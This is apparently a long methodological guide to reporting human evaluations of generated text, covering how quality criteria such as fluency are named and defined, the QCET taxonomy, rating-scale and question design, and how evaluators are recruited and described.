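The coders often disagreed about which criterion a paper had assessed. In their second test, on ten papers from a 2020 conference, Krippendorff's alpha for the normalised criterion was 0.12 among all nine coders and 0.19 among four pairs who had agreed on joint answers. The five coders who agreed most with each other reached 0.25.

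This matters because nine people divided the papers between them. If one coder tended to read "fluent" as grammatical and another as readable, fluency would have had two mappings even if every paper had meant the same thing by it. Some of the 15 mappings are probably due to differences between coders.

Howcroft and colleagues give three reasons for the low scores. The papers were often unclear about what evaluators had judged. Coders found it difficult to separate the quality from the way evaluators assessed it. Coders could also assign several criteria to one name, which made exact matches harder. Howcroft and colleagues therefore used a version of alpha that gives partial credit for overlapping labels. If one coder chose grammaticality and another chose grammaticality and coherence, they shared one label out of two, which counts as half a disagreement.

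However, it doesn't count partial agreement. If one coder chose grammaticality and another chose correctness of form, a more general criterion above it in the tree, they would count as disagreeing completely.

The same feature of the tree makes the count of 15 for fluency seem more striking than it is. Three of the seven single criteria are very general: that the text is good, good in form, or good in both form and content. Coders may have chosen these because a paper said too little to justify anything narrower. The other four single criteria, flow, grammaticality, readability and human-likeness, are specific, and the rest of the 15 are combinations of criteria.

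Words that papers use often probably also pick up more meanings, because they have more chances to. Howcroft and colleagues point out that "clarity" was also common, yet papers used it for only four qualities. But the table they cite counts how often evaluators judged clarity under any name, so it does not show how often papers used the word.

The team revised the guidelines again after this test and used the new version for all 165 papers. The final mapping may therefore be more reliable than the agreement scores of 0.12 to 0.25 suggest, but the team did not publish a new score.

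I would not rely on 15 as the number of meanings, or read much into small differences between names. The finding that fluency has several meanings is much safer, because the printed definitions contradict each other regardless of how the coders classified them. The low agreement between coders is partly a result of this inconsistent use of terms.

### Usage since 2020

Recent papers do not show that the field has settled on common names. Yang and colleagues extracted 7,418 different strings for quality criteria from papers published between 2020 and 2025. This count is not comparable with the earlier 204, because it covers far more papers and counts "fluency" and "Fluency" separately. It also includes some extraction errors.

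Two people checked a sample of 155 of those strings and gave the category assignments average scores of 4.45 and 4.81 out of 5. But they were rating an answer that a model had proposed, which is easier than choosing one independently, and a sensible category for a name can still be wrong for a particular paper. For example, the models put "factual consistency" under truth about the outside world and "faithfulness" under consistency with the input. A summary that repeats an error from its source article is faithful but untrue, so readers need a definition to know whether a "factual consistency" score measures truth or consistency with the source.

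Mei and colleagues found that papers from 2024 and 2025 vary widely in the criteria they use, even for the same task. Some variety across tasks is reasonable. Coherence was especially common in work on stories and correctness in question answering, while informativeness and faithfulness were more prominent in summarisation. Mei and colleagues grouped names by their word stems, so their analysis cannot detect when two papers use "coherence" in different senses, but they warn that the variety makes it hard to tell whether studies measure similar things.

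The qualities people judge are more stable than the names they give them. Belz and colleagues examined 120 papers from 2022 to 2024 and found 455 uses of quality criteria across human evaluations and automatic metrics. They had to add 19 criteria to their existing list of 92, and nearly all of the new ones came from automatic metrics. The same people built the list and assigned the criteria, so they may have been more inclined to find a match. Still, the result suggests that a standard list could cover most human evaluations.

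The same problem affects LLM judges, since researchers usually have to tell them what to rate. In a hand-checked set of 70 papers, Yang and colleagues found that the judges' scores correlated fairly well with human scores for overall quality, but the median correlation was around 0.4 or lower for fluency and coherence. They also cite work that questions the judges' reliability, including a 2024 study by Hu and colleagues on whether LLM judges confuse quality criteria.

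A low correlation between a model's fluency scores and human scores can have several causes. The model's scores may partly reflect other criteria, or the human evaluators may have understood fluency differently from one another. Most of the texts may also have been so fluent that there was little difference to rate. If the model's prompt defines fluency as correct grammar and the human evaluators saw only the word "fluency", the two sets of scores may measure different qualities.

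## Naming and defining what is rated

A write-up can make a criterion clear by stating four things about it:

1. the name that evaluators saw, or the fact that they saw none;
2. the definition that evaluators saw, word for word;
3. the definition that the authors use in the paper;
4. the closest criterion in a published standard list.

The name and definition that evaluators saw could have guided their ratings, but a definition that the authors wrote later for the paper could not, however precise it is. The standard criterion helps readers find evaluations that rated the same quality under other names.

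A criterion's name, definition and question can describe different qualities. Belz and colleagues discuss a 2018 study by Novikova and colleagues that reports a criterion called naturalness. The study gives no definition but prints the question "Could the utterance have been produced by a native speaker?" A native speaker could easily say "Is your bank account overdrawn?", but it would be an unnatural thing to say while giving cooking instructions. Belz and colleagues therefore classify the criterion as native speaker likeness. In such cases, they go by the question and instructions, because evaluators respond to those.

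### Separating the quality from its measurement

Authors often define a criterion by describing how they measured it. A 2012 paper by Allman and colleagues defined "productivity" by comparing how much text a translator could translate in a given time with how much machine output the same person could edit. Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020), in *Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods*, argue that the quality assessed there was the overall quality of the translation, and that speed was only the way of measuring it. They break an evaluation down as follows:

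quality criterion + evaluation mode = evaluation measure

evaluation measure + experiment design = evaluation method

The mode consists of three choices: whether the assessment is objective or subjective, whether evaluators see outputs from one system or from several together, and whether the assessment is intrinsic or extrinsic. The experiment design covers 12 other properties, such as the number of evaluators, the size of the scale and the instructions.

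Suppose the criterion is a summary's consistency with its source article. Asking people for their opinion of one summary at a time makes it a measure, and specifying three evaluators, 100 articles and a five-point scale makes the measure a method. Switching to a seven-point scale would change only the method. Showing two systems' summaries side by side would change the measure, but the criterion would still be consistency.

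To find the criterion in an existing evaluation, Belz and colleagues ask, "What does this evaluation consider a better system to be?" They apply this question to two studies that look very different. In Qu and Green (2002), eight users made flight reservations through a dialogue system, which logged how long each dialogue took. Xu and Mease (2009) compared two search algorithms. They collected 100 tasks by paying people to describe a difficult search they had recently attempted, then timed 200 other paid participants who attempted these tasks.

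In both cases, a better system lets the user complete a task more quickly. Belz and colleagues call this criterion Task Completion Speed, using "speed" rather than "time" because they name criteria after the good end of the scale, where there is one. The number of users, the source of the tasks and the choice between dialogue and typed keywords describe the evaluation design or the systems rather than the criterion.

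They expect two well-designed evaluations of this criterion to rank the same system higher most of the time, if both test the same pair of systems on the same task and data. The two studies cannot show whether this assumption holds because they involved different systems.

Recorded times do not by themselves show which criterion is being evaluated. The makers of a chatbot for lonely people might want conversations to last longer, so a slower system would be better. Belz and colleagues have a separate criterion for this, Interaction Completion Speed, for which either faster or slower can be better.

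The distinction between a quality and how it is measured can also change. In 2020, Belz and colleagues gave reading time and self-reported ease of reading the same criterion properties but different modes. Their later list has separate criteria for readability and speed of understanding, so the two would probably now count as different qualities.

### The classification

The 2020 paper describes a criterion by three properties with three possible values each, which gives 27 groups. The later list, QCET, keeps the three properties but adds a fourth value, target output, to the property called frame of reference. The target output is a model answer, such as a human translation, against which researchers compare the system's output.

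| Property | Value | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame of reference | Output alone | Nothing else is needed to judge it | Fluency |
| | Input | Compared with what the system received | Translation accuracy |
| | Target output | Compared with a model answer | Similarity to target outputs |
| | External standard | Compared with facts, a style guide or a user's needs | Factual truth |
| Type of quality | Correctness | Errors are countable, and a perfect output has none | Spelling accuracy |
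| | Goodness | One output can be better than another, but there is no general test for a perfect one | Humanlikeness |
| | Feature | More may be better or worse, depending on the purpose | Formality |
| Aspect | Form | How something is said | Grammaticality |
| | Content | What is said | Coverage of topics |
| | Both | The output as a whole | Clarity |

Each criterion has a code that records its place. Grammaticality is QOC-f-1: quality of the *output* alone, *correctness*, *form*, first in its group.

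The 27 groups were too coarse to identify a single criterion. Belz and colleagues grouped three criteria from 2020 papers, faithfulness, content similarity and content preservation, under correctness of content relative to the input. But the definition of faithfulness requires both that a text contain only information supported by a table and that it cover as much of the table as possible. A text consisting of one sentence supported by the table would do well on the first requirement but badly on the second. QCET has a separate criterion for each, Absence of Additions and Absence of Omissions.

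### Finding a place for "adequacy"

Suppose the authors of the invented write-up used "adequacy" to mean that a summary covers the article's main points. They repeat the evaluation, and this time evaluators underline the main points in each article and mark any that the summary leaves out. A better system, on this view, produces summaries that leave out fewer main points. The criterion's place in QCET follows from that answer:

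1. Evaluators have to compare the summary with the article and nothing else, so the frame of reference is the input.
2. They can count missing points, and a perfect summary has none missing, so the type is correctness.
3. The wording of the summary does not matter, so the aspect is content.
4. This group has four criteria: Absence of Omissions, Absence of Additions, Consistency with Input, and Coverage of Topics.

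Absence of Omissions suits outputs that should express everything in the input. Belz and colleagues reject it for a system that writes hotel highlights, because highlights are supposed to leave things out. Summaries are too, so the remaining option is Coverage of Topics (QIC-c-4). The match is imperfect, since a summary could mention a council's budget but omit the main point, that the council rejected it.

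Other meanings of "adequacy" lead elsewhere:

| What the authors meant by an adequate summary | Closest QCET criterion |
|---|---|
| It does not contradict the article | Consistency with Input (QIC-c-3) |
| It adds nothing that is not in the article | Absence of Additions (QIC-c-2) |
| It is relevant to the article | Relevance to Input (QIG-c-3) |
| It gives readers the information they need | Usefulness for Task/Information Need (QEG-w-3.1) |

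The authors could then report the criterion like this:

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Name shown to evaluators | Coverage of main points |
| Definition shown to evaluators | "A summary covers the main points if it includes every point you underlined in the article. Ignore its grammar and style." |
| Definition in the paper | A better system produces summaries that leave out fewer of the article's main points. |
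| Standard criterion | Closest to Coverage of Topics (QIC-c-4) in QCET, September 2025 version. Evaluators judged points, which are narrower than topics. |

The code should not replace the definition, because two careful authors could choose different codes for the same criterion. In their hotel example, Belz and colleagues place the requirement that highlights capture all the most important selling points under goodness, reasoning that nobody is identifying errors, and suggest Relevance to Input. But an evaluator could count a missing selling point as an error, as in the summary example. A text can also be relevant throughout and still miss half the selling points.

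Authors should print the criterion's name as well as its code, since the codes are easy to get wrong. A footnote in the September 2025 version of QCET itself gives Absence of Omissions the code for Absence of Additions.

### Where the criteria come from

QCET calls its approach descriptive because it lists what researchers already evaluate, not what they should evaluate. Each criterion has its most common existing name where that name was clear enough.

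They started with the 71 criteria from the survey by Howcroft and colleagues. They reorganised these and added others from their own knowledge of the field, but only if they could find a published evaluation that had used them. This brought the list to 92. Two later surveys of 60 papers each produced the 19 further criteria mentioned earlier.

Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025) report a total of 933 evaluation experiments as the evidence for *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design*. This total adds the 478 assessments in the first survey to the 455 uses of criteria in the two later ones, so the number of separate experiments is smaller.

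That paper, published in July 2025, reports 114 criteria. The longer version from September 2025 reports 111, the sum of 92 starting criteria and 19 additions. The July paper also reports 19 additions, which implies a starting list of 95, but it does not give that figure. Neither version explains the difference. The authors may have removed or merged a few criteria, or changed which entries they counted. The discrepancy is too small to affect most users, but it is a reason to state which version a paper used.

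### Whether the list inherits the confusion

QCET is based on existing practice, so it could preserve some of the problems it is supposed to solve, but it does remove others. For example, papers often treat readability and fluency as the same thing, and QCET separates them. Under QCET, a text made of very short, repetitive sentences would be readable but not fluent.

QCET's definition of fluency, that a better system produces more fluent outputs, is circular, like one of the definitions its makers criticise. They did this on purpose, to avoid defining one criterion with words that name another, such as "grammatical". The accompanying note is more useful, explaining that a fluent text flows well and does not bring the reader up short. Authors who adopt the criterion should give evaluators something like this note, because the formal definition would not help them.

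Informativeness can still mean, according to its note, that a text packs a lot of information into few words, that it gives the right amount of information for the situation, or both. Long-winded medical instructions could contain everything a patient needs and still rate poorly in the first sense.

Some definitions also leave part of the meaning for authors to specify. Relevance to Input (QIG-c-3), for example, means that outputs are more relevant "in a given sense". One paper could correctly cite it for replies that stay on topic, and another for replies that answer the user's question.

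The original grouping may also be wrong, because the 71 starting criteria rest on coders' judgements of what papers had evaluated, and agreement on those judgements was low. This matters more for claims about what past papers measured than for someone designing a new evaluation, who can read a QCET entry and decide whether it describes what they want to know.

### Standard names or tailored criteria

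The main argument for standard names is that they let readers recognise when two evaluations assess the same quality. They also save authors from inventing definitions, and each QCET entry includes sample questions and examples of published use. Belz and colleagues add that regulators could use the standard names. If a law required an AI developer to test its system's accuracy, a shared list would help the developer and the regulator check that they meant the same kind of accuracy.

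The argument for tailored criteria is that evaluations exist to answer particular questions. A hotel company wants to know whether highlights sell the hotel, and a general criterion such as informativeness may miss this. In Kamath and colleagues' study of hotel highlights, evaluators judged informativeness and clarity, which together only partly cover whether the highlights include the main selling points. A standard list of criteria can also never cover every feature, because researchers can build a system to have almost any property and then need to test for it.

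In 2020, Belz and colleagues did not go as far as proposing standard names. They thought that wide adoption of such names would make evaluations much easier to compare, but that it "seems unrealistic for now" because researchers were so used to designing their own evaluations.

There can also be more than one standard set of criteria. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021) sorts more than 27 criteria into seven groups. It puts adequacy, naturalness, humanness and overall quality in a single group for general opinions of a text. QCET separates naturalness from humanlikeness because judging naturalness requires a context. An author who cites "standard criteria" without naming the list therefore tells readers little about what was rated.

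I think evaluations can get most of the benefits of both tailoring and a standard by tailoring the question that evaluators see and giving readers a standard label for it. The hotel company can ask about selling points and still report the closest QCET criterion. If its question combines several criteria, it can list them all. If none fits, it can say so, which is more useful than a forced match. A standard does harm mainly when authors replace a precise question with a vaguer one to fit the list.

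### Uptake

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), the first version of the HEDS reporting form, includes the 2020 classification. For every criterion, authors answer one question about each of the three properties.

Standard names have spread more slowly. In *QCET*, Belz, Mille and colleagues (2024) report that researchers still used widely differing names and definitions four years after the first proposals. They describe the original list of criteria as unwieldy and hard to learn, and offer a searchable online version.

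The largest known use of QCET is the 2026 analysis by Yang and colleagues, whose standard categories for the 7,418 criterion names came from its list of 111. They had to add six:

- absence of toxic or harmful content;
- absence of bias and stereotypes;
- engagingness;
- empathy;
- creativity;
- appropriateness of refusals, for systems that decline some requests.

They also set up a separate category for overall quality and preference, which 499 papers had asked human evaluators to judge.

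Only six additions were needed for so many names, which suggests that QCET covers most of what researchers evaluate. QCET omits bias as a criterion because its developers had left social, legal and ethical criteria for a separate taxonomy, where harmful content arguably belongs too. The absence of engagingness is more surprising, because Yang and colleagues found it to be one of the criteria most closely associated with human evaluations of dialogue systems. However, some of the additions might have fitted existing criteria if the models had received definitions as well as names.

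This shows that QCET is useful for analysing other people's papers, but nobody seems to have counted how many authors use it to name the criteria in their own.

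## Reporting the questions, instructions and rating scale

Evaluators respond to the instructions, question and options on their screen, so authors should publish all three exactly as they appeared there.

A paraphrase such as "evaluators rated fluency from 1 to 5" is not enough, because it leaves out what the scores mean. A summary with one wrong verb ending could easily get a 5 if 5 stands for "very fluent", but a careful evaluator would give it at most a 4 if 5 stands for "flawless". A system that often makes small mistakes would score lower on the second scale, and a reader of the paraphrase could not tell why.

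Few papers report the wording of the questions that evaluators answered. In *This is a Problem, Don’t You Agree?*, Schoch, Yang and Ji (2020) examined 51 human evaluations from 2019 and 2020 and found the wording in only eight.

### What to publish

Howcroft and colleagues ask authors to give the full question with all its possible responses, and to put the complete instructions in an appendix. A full set of materials would contain:

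- the instructions, including any that the researchers gave aloud;
- the question, word for word and in the language evaluators read;
- every response option, with its label and any number shown beside it;
- the worked examples that evaluators saw, with the scores attached to them;
- what else was on the screen, such as the source text or other systems' outputs;
- the order of the questions and outputs, and how the researchers chose it;
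- whether evaluators knew which system, or which person, had written each text;
- a screenshot of the interface or, better, a working copy.

Worked examples can accidentally favour one system. Schoch and colleagues imagine a researcher who has spent a long time reading the output of their own system for writing formal sentences. The researcher then picks examples of good formal sentences that happen to resemble that output, and evaluators judge every system against them.

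Even direct scores can depend on which outputs an evaluator sees together. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk* (2021) reports that crowd workers could not distinguish model-written stories from human-written ones, but their ratings improved when they saw the two together. In machine translation, according to *Beyond Prompts* (2026), one evaluator commonly sees several translations of the same source, which makes the scores partly relative.

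Evaluators who know whose system they are judging may try to please its makers. Schoch and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Dell and colleagues in which people were more likely to prefer a product if they knew the interviewer had developed it, even when it was worse. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that LLM judges' scores also changed depending on what the researchers told them about a text's author.

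A screenshot of the rating interface shows the layout, but not whether a slider started in the middle or whether evaluators could go back and change an answer. A working copy shows these details too, but it may stop working if the platform changes, so a screenshot is worth including as well.

### What readers need to know about each instrument

| Instrument | What evaluators do | Details needed to read the scores |
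|---|---|---|
| Verbal scale | Choose a worded option, such as "good" | Every label, in order, and the numbers that the authors later gave them |
| Numeric scale | Choose a number | The number of points, which end is better, and the labels at the ends and in between |
| Likert agreement scale | Agree or disagree with several statements | Every statement, the agreement labels, and how the authors combined the answers |
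| Slider | Place a marker on a line | The end labels, any visible marks, the starting position, and how positions became scores |
| Ranking | Put several outputs in order | The number of outputs on a screen, whether evaluators could give ties, and how ranks became system scores |
| Pairwise choice | Pick the better of two outputs | The criterion, any tie option, any degrees of preference, and which output appeared first |
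| Error marking | Highlight errors and classify them | The error types and severity levels, their definitions, and the points deducted for each |

The labels on a verbal scale are not always balanced. The middle option is favourable on a scale of "poor, fair, good, very good, excellent", but probably neutral on a scale from "very poor" to "very good". An average of 3.2 therefore means different things on the two scales.

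Slider ratings can look more precise than they are. *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines* (Ruan, Wang and Wan, 2024) reproduces instructions from a 2021 study by Kim and colleagues, whose evaluators gave a single score from 0 to 100 covering both meaning and grammar. They were to deduct 30 points for a serious error of meaning, 25 for an incomplete sentence and 5 to 10 for a missing conjunction. Readers can tell only from the published instructions that a score of 70 could mean either a serious error of meaning or an incomplete sentence and a missing conjunction.

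Papers that use rankings need to report how many outputs were ranked at a time, because second place out of five is better than second place out of two. They also need to report whether ties were allowed. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), which covers a contest between 20 systems and a baseline, reports that evaluators ranked five randomly selected outputs at a time and could give ties.

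Including ties can change the main result of a pairwise comparison. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), evaluators rated the two answers equally good in 39 of 96 comparisons. In the other 57, they agreed with an LLM judge 41 times, which is 72% of those 57 but only 43% of all 96. The paper gives the number of ties, so readers can calculate both percentages.

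If evaluators have no tie option, they must choose a winner even when they see no difference. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) gave its evaluators the option "About the same", which they chose in 22% of ratings. In a few sentences, the paper also reports which criteria the evaluators were asked to consider, that they did not know which model was involved, and that the dialogues were in random order.

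When evaluators mark errors, which text scores higher can depend on how many points are deducted for each type of error. Suppose one translation has one major error and another has three minor ones. Deducting five points for a major error and one for a minor error gives the second translation the higher score, but if the deduction for a major error is only two points, the first scores higher.

### What a Likert scale is

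A Likert scale is a set of statements about one subject, each with the same options for agreement. Researchers add up or average a person's answers to get one score. For the readability of a summary, the statements might be:

| Statement | One evaluator's answer, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree") |
|---|---|
| I understood the summary the first time I read it. | 4 |
| The sentences were easy to follow. | 5 |
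| I always knew who or what the summary was referring to. | 4 |
| I could explain the summary to someone else. | 3 |

This evaluator's score is 16 ÷ 4, or 4.0. Each statement with its response options is a Likert item, and the four items together form the Likert scale.

Papers on text generation often use the term "Likert scale" for a single item, or for any scale with about five points. *The use of rating and Likert scales in Natural Language Generation* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019) reviewed 135 papers from ten years of specialist conferences. It classed 48 as using rating scales and 37 as using Likert scales. Only one of the 37 combined its items into a score, while the rest analysed each item separately. Of the 135 papers, 64 either did not name the type of scale or named it imprecisely.

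Misusing the term "Likert scale" can mislead readers. Someone who sees "five-point Likert scale" may assume that evaluators rated their agreement with several statements, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", even if they answered only one question, with options from "very poor" to "very good".

Amidei and colleagues argue that when one person rates several items with the same labels, we can assume that person treats the steps between the labels as equal. Different people may not see the same distance between "agree" and "strongly agree", so averaging their answers to a single item needs a separate justification. Of 68 papers that treated the points as evenly spaced, three justified doing so. Whether the points are evenly spaced also affects the choice of statistical test.

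Authors can avoid the problem by writing "a five-point rating scale" or "one statement with five degrees of agreement", and then printing the labels.

### Experiments that changed the instrument

Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018), in *RankME*, tested how much the design of an evaluation affects its results. They took the first 100 outputs from each of three systems that turn data into text, and had three crowd workers rate each output for informativeness, naturalness and overall quality. They used three instruments:

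- a six-point scale, which they call a Likert scale although each criterion had just one question;
- magnitude estimation, in which evaluators compare a text with a reference text that has a fixed score, and double that score if the text seems twice as good;
- RankME, a version of magnitude estimation in which evaluators also see and rank the outputs of all the systems together.

They used each instrument in two set-ups. In one, evaluators rated all three criteria in a single task. In the other, they rated each criterion in a separate task, and those rating naturalness did not see the input data.

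| Instrument | Correlation of naturalness with quality: one task | Separate tasks | Agreement on quality: one task | Separate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-point scale | 0.54 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| Magnitude estimation | 0.44 | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| RankME | 0.28 | −0.04 | 0.10 | 0.68 |

The agreement figures are intra-class correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement. Separate tasks gave much higher agreement on quality with all three instruments, but agreement on informativeness fell from 0.93 to 0.78 on the six-point scale.

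On that scale, the set-up seems to have changed what evaluators meant by quality. In the single task, quality correlated at 0.54 with naturalness and 0.00 with informativeness. In separate tasks, the correlations were −0.01 and 0.54. The question about quality was the same both times, so readers need to know the task's layout as well as its wording. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the change came from separating the tasks and how much from hiding the input.

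The systems' rankings also depended on the instrument. With separate tasks, TGen scored significantly lower than the other two systems for naturalness on the six-point scale, but there were no significant differences on the other instruments. Only RankME separated all three systems on quality. Novikova and colleagues released the instructions, interface code and ratings, so other researchers can examine the designs.

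In a contest that used RankME with separate tasks, SHEFF2 won for naturalness and SLUG won for quality. *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (2019) found that evaluators of dialogue were more consistent with continuous scales than with Likert scales.

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, compared three ways of judging translations from ten pairs of systems. Professional translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or chose the better of two, with options for "much better" and "about the same". The same three translators judged each translation all three ways, so only the task changed.

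Nine of the ten pairs came out in the same order every time. But in five pairs, the task determined whether the difference was significant at the usual 5% level. Three of the five were:

| Systems | Errors, one at a time | Errors, side by side | Choice of the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HW-TSC and ONLINE-A (Chinese to English) | HW-TSC ahead, p = 0.277 | HW-TSC ahead, p = 0.234 | HW-TSC ahead, p < 0.001 |
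| ONLINE-A and ONLINE-Y (English to German) | ONLINE-A ahead, p = 0.029 | ONLINE-A ahead, p = 0.014 | ONLINE-Y ahead, p = 0.258 |
| Human translation and GPT-4 (English to German) | Human ahead, p = 0.037 | Human ahead, p = 0.412 | Human ahead, p = 0.027 |

This is partly because translators were inconsistent when they saw only one translation at a time. When two Chinese-to-English systems made the same error, translators marked it consistently 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68% of the time if they saw them side by side. Ties were also less common when translators saw the translations separately (about 7%) than when they chose the better translation (16% to 19%).

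The systems in each pair were deliberately close in quality, so results for very different systems should depend less on the task. The first task took place in 2023 and the others in 2024, and the translators may have changed their habits in between.

Different evaluation methods can also appear to give opposite results. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar describe a 2020 study of generated Finnish poems in which evaluators preferred standard Finnish to dialect on every five-point question. When they saw two versions side by side, they more often associated the dialect version with originality and creativity. But the side-by-side evaluation asked about different qualities, so the change of method may not explain the opposite results.

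*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Thomas Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) studied the labelling of tweets, not generated text. It reanalysed 44,900 human ratings of the same 3,000 tweets, collected with five versions of the task. People labelled about 6 percentage points fewer tweets as offensive when they judged offensive language and hate speech together instead of separately. Language models labelled about 3 percentage points more as offensive when they judged both together, with offensive language first. A test on people therefore cannot show how changing the task will affect an LLM judge's labels.

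The scale also affects LLM judges. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), changing a scale's format, range or sign moved about 20% of texts into a different category, and a detailed scoring guide did not help. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that models agreed best with people on a scale from 0 to 5. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that irrelevant features, such as an assertive tone, swayed models more in pairwise choices than in direct scoring. Authors who compare an LLM judge with people should therefore publish the question and scale given to each.

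### Leading questions

There is less direct evidence about the wording of questions. Schoch and colleagues give the example "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?", which suggests that A is more fluent. A neutral version would be "How do sentences A and B compare in fluency?"

Instructions can be leading too. In another of their examples, a researcher's system ends every sentence with a full stop, and the instructions describe such sentences as more formal than those ending with an exclamation mark. Evaluators who follow the instructions will favour that system.

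These examples are hypothetical. Schoch and colleagues support them with experiments from psychology and research on computer use, but did not test them on generated text, so the likely size of the effect in these evaluations is unknown. Publishing the question takes little effort and lets readers judge whether it was leading.

### Defects in published guidelines

Ruan and colleagues checked the instructions that papers publish. They found 677 papers with human evaluations at three major conferences from 2020 to 2022, and 202 of these (30%) had released their guidelines. Some papers had more than one set, for a total of 227.

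Four trained students looked for defects. Two of them labelled each set, and a third decided where they disagreed. Cohen's kappa was 0.72, which is high for this kind of work. They found at least one defect in 77% of the guidelines. The categories were as follows, plus one for other problems:

| Defect | Example | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous definition | Evaluators check a summary against "the source", which could include common knowledge | Specify that only the input document counts |
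| Unclear rating | "Rate the quality of the website" | Name the aspects to judge and label the points |
| Edge cases | Evaluators rank summaries with no advice on equally good ones | Allow equal ranks |
| Unconscious bias | Evaluators learn that the first summary is the human-written one | Show all the summaries in random order |
| Prior knowledge | Evaluators must use an unfamiliar tool | Provide training |
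| Inflexible instructions | Evaluators score coherence one sentence at a time | Have them judge the whole summary |
| Ethical issues | The guidelines do not mention whether reviewers agreed to the use of their reviews | Confirm consent and remove personal details |

Ambiguous definitions and unclear ratings were the most common problems. In a 2022 study of image captions, for example, evaluators had to choose the caption that was more "descriptive and/or figurative". One evaluator could pick a plain, detailed caption and another a metaphor, and both would be following the instructions.

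Some defects counted in the 77%, such as a missing note about consent, are real faults but unlikely to change anyone's score, so the figure doesn't measure how many guidelines produced bad ratings. Ruan and colleagues also report that guidelines with more defects generally had lower agreement between evaluators. But their two examples come from different tasks, so the tasks themselves may explain the difference.

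They also tested whether language models could find the defects. The best method, which used text-davinci-003, got 80% of the individual labels right for published guidelines. But it scored only 0.54 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed defects and false alarms. Guidelines written by GPT-3.5 had fewer defects than the published ones, but more than half still had at least one. Both models are several generations old, so current ones may do better.

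### Rewriting "How fluent is this summary?"

This question has the two most common defects. It does not explain what "fluent" means, and it gives evaluators no guidance on how to use the scale. The authors must first decide which quality they want to know about. If it is grammaticality, they could write:

> How many grammatical errors does this summary contain? Count wrong verb forms, missing or extra words, and incomplete sentences. If a mistake occurs twice, count it twice. Ignore spelling, punctuation, style, and whether the summary is true or makes sense. For example, "The council has reject the plan" contains one error, and "The museum closed in 1990 because it first opened in 2005" contains none.

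| Label shown to evaluators | Score recorded |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| One | 4 |
| Two | 3 |
| Three or four | 2 |
| Five or more | 1 |
| I can't tell | No score |

The paper would then report the criterion as grammaticality and print the whole text above. It would also describe the screen: "Evaluators saw one summary at a time, in random order, without the article or the name of the system. They saw the labels but not the scores."

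This version counts all errors as equally serious. It suits summaries of similar length, because longer ones have more room for errors. It also doesn't measure how well the text flows, which authors could assess in a separate task by asking, "How many of the sentences follow on clearly from the one before?", with the options "all", "most", "about half", "few" and "none".

A small pilot would show whether the labels are useful. If evaluators choose "none" for nearly every summary, the question is clear but does not distinguish between the systems, and researchers should consider a different criterion.

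## Reporting who the evaluators were and how they were recruited

In the invented write-up, the only description of the evaluators is "three annotators". Readers need to know more, because two groups of people can answer the same question differently, sometimes enough to change which system is rated best.

| What to state | Invented example | Doubt it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment source | Subscribers to a local newspaper | Do the evaluators resemble the intended readers? |
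| Platform and dates | Prolific, 3 to 5 March 2026 | Could another team recruit from the same pool? |
| Entry requirements and tests | 95% approval rate; eight of ten correct on a reading test | Who could not take part, and did anyone check that the rest could do the task? |
| Language proficiency | First language English, by their own account | Would they notice unnatural wording? |
| Subject expertise, and the evidence for it | Nurses, whose registration we checked | Would they notice a false medical statement? |
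| Training | Ten practice summaries with feedback | Did they understand the task as the authors meant it? |
| Payment per task and per hour | £3 for a median of 15 minutes, or £12 an hour | Was the pay fair, and did it reward rushing? |
| Relation to the authors | Two colleagues who had not worked on either system | Did they have a reason to favour one system? |
| Consent and ethics review | Written consent; approved by the university's committee | Did they know what they were agreeing to, and did anyone independent consider the risks? |

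A label such as "expert" is not enough. Mei and colleagues found that half of the papers with some information about evaluators' backgrounds used domain experts, but they had to rely on each paper's own description of its evaluators. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people interpret "they", recruited local students who had done well in linguistics classes and people on Prolific who identified themselves as linguists. A paper could call both groups "linguists", but the researchers had evidence of ability only for the students.

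Evaluators' relation to the authors may also differ within one study. *AVCC* (2026) presents a collection of video conversations and reports a study in which people guessed who would speak next. Of the participants, 103 were recruited on Prolific and 85 through the authors' own personal network. Friends may take more care than strangers, or try harder to please, and readers can consider this only because the paper gives both numbers.

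### How platform settings shape the sample

Researchers who post a task on a crowdsourcing platform can restrict which workers see it. They commonly restrict it by country, number of tasks completed, or approval rate, which is the share of a worker's completed tasks that the people paying for them accepted.

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, tested these settings on 200 short stories by human writers. Three workers rated each story from 1 to 5 for several qualities. The stories and questions stayed the same, but each run used entirely new workers:

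| Workers allowed to take part | Coherence: mean | Coherence: alpha | Relevance: mean | Relevance: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 3.92 | 0.02 | 3.66 | 0.13 |
| Approval rate above 90% | 4.07 | 0.06 | 3.67 | 0.07 |
| Also at least 1,000 approved tasks | 3.85 | 0.08 | 3.60 | 0.18 |
| Also in an English-speaking country, day 1 | 4.11 | 0.14 | 3.71 | 0.27 |
| The same settings, day 2 | 3.92 | −0.03 | 3.71 | 0.02 |
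| The same settings, day 3 | 4.05 | 0.13 | 3.46 | 0.26 |
| The same approval rate and tasks, but only other countries | 3.45 | −0.01 | 3.25 | 0.03 |

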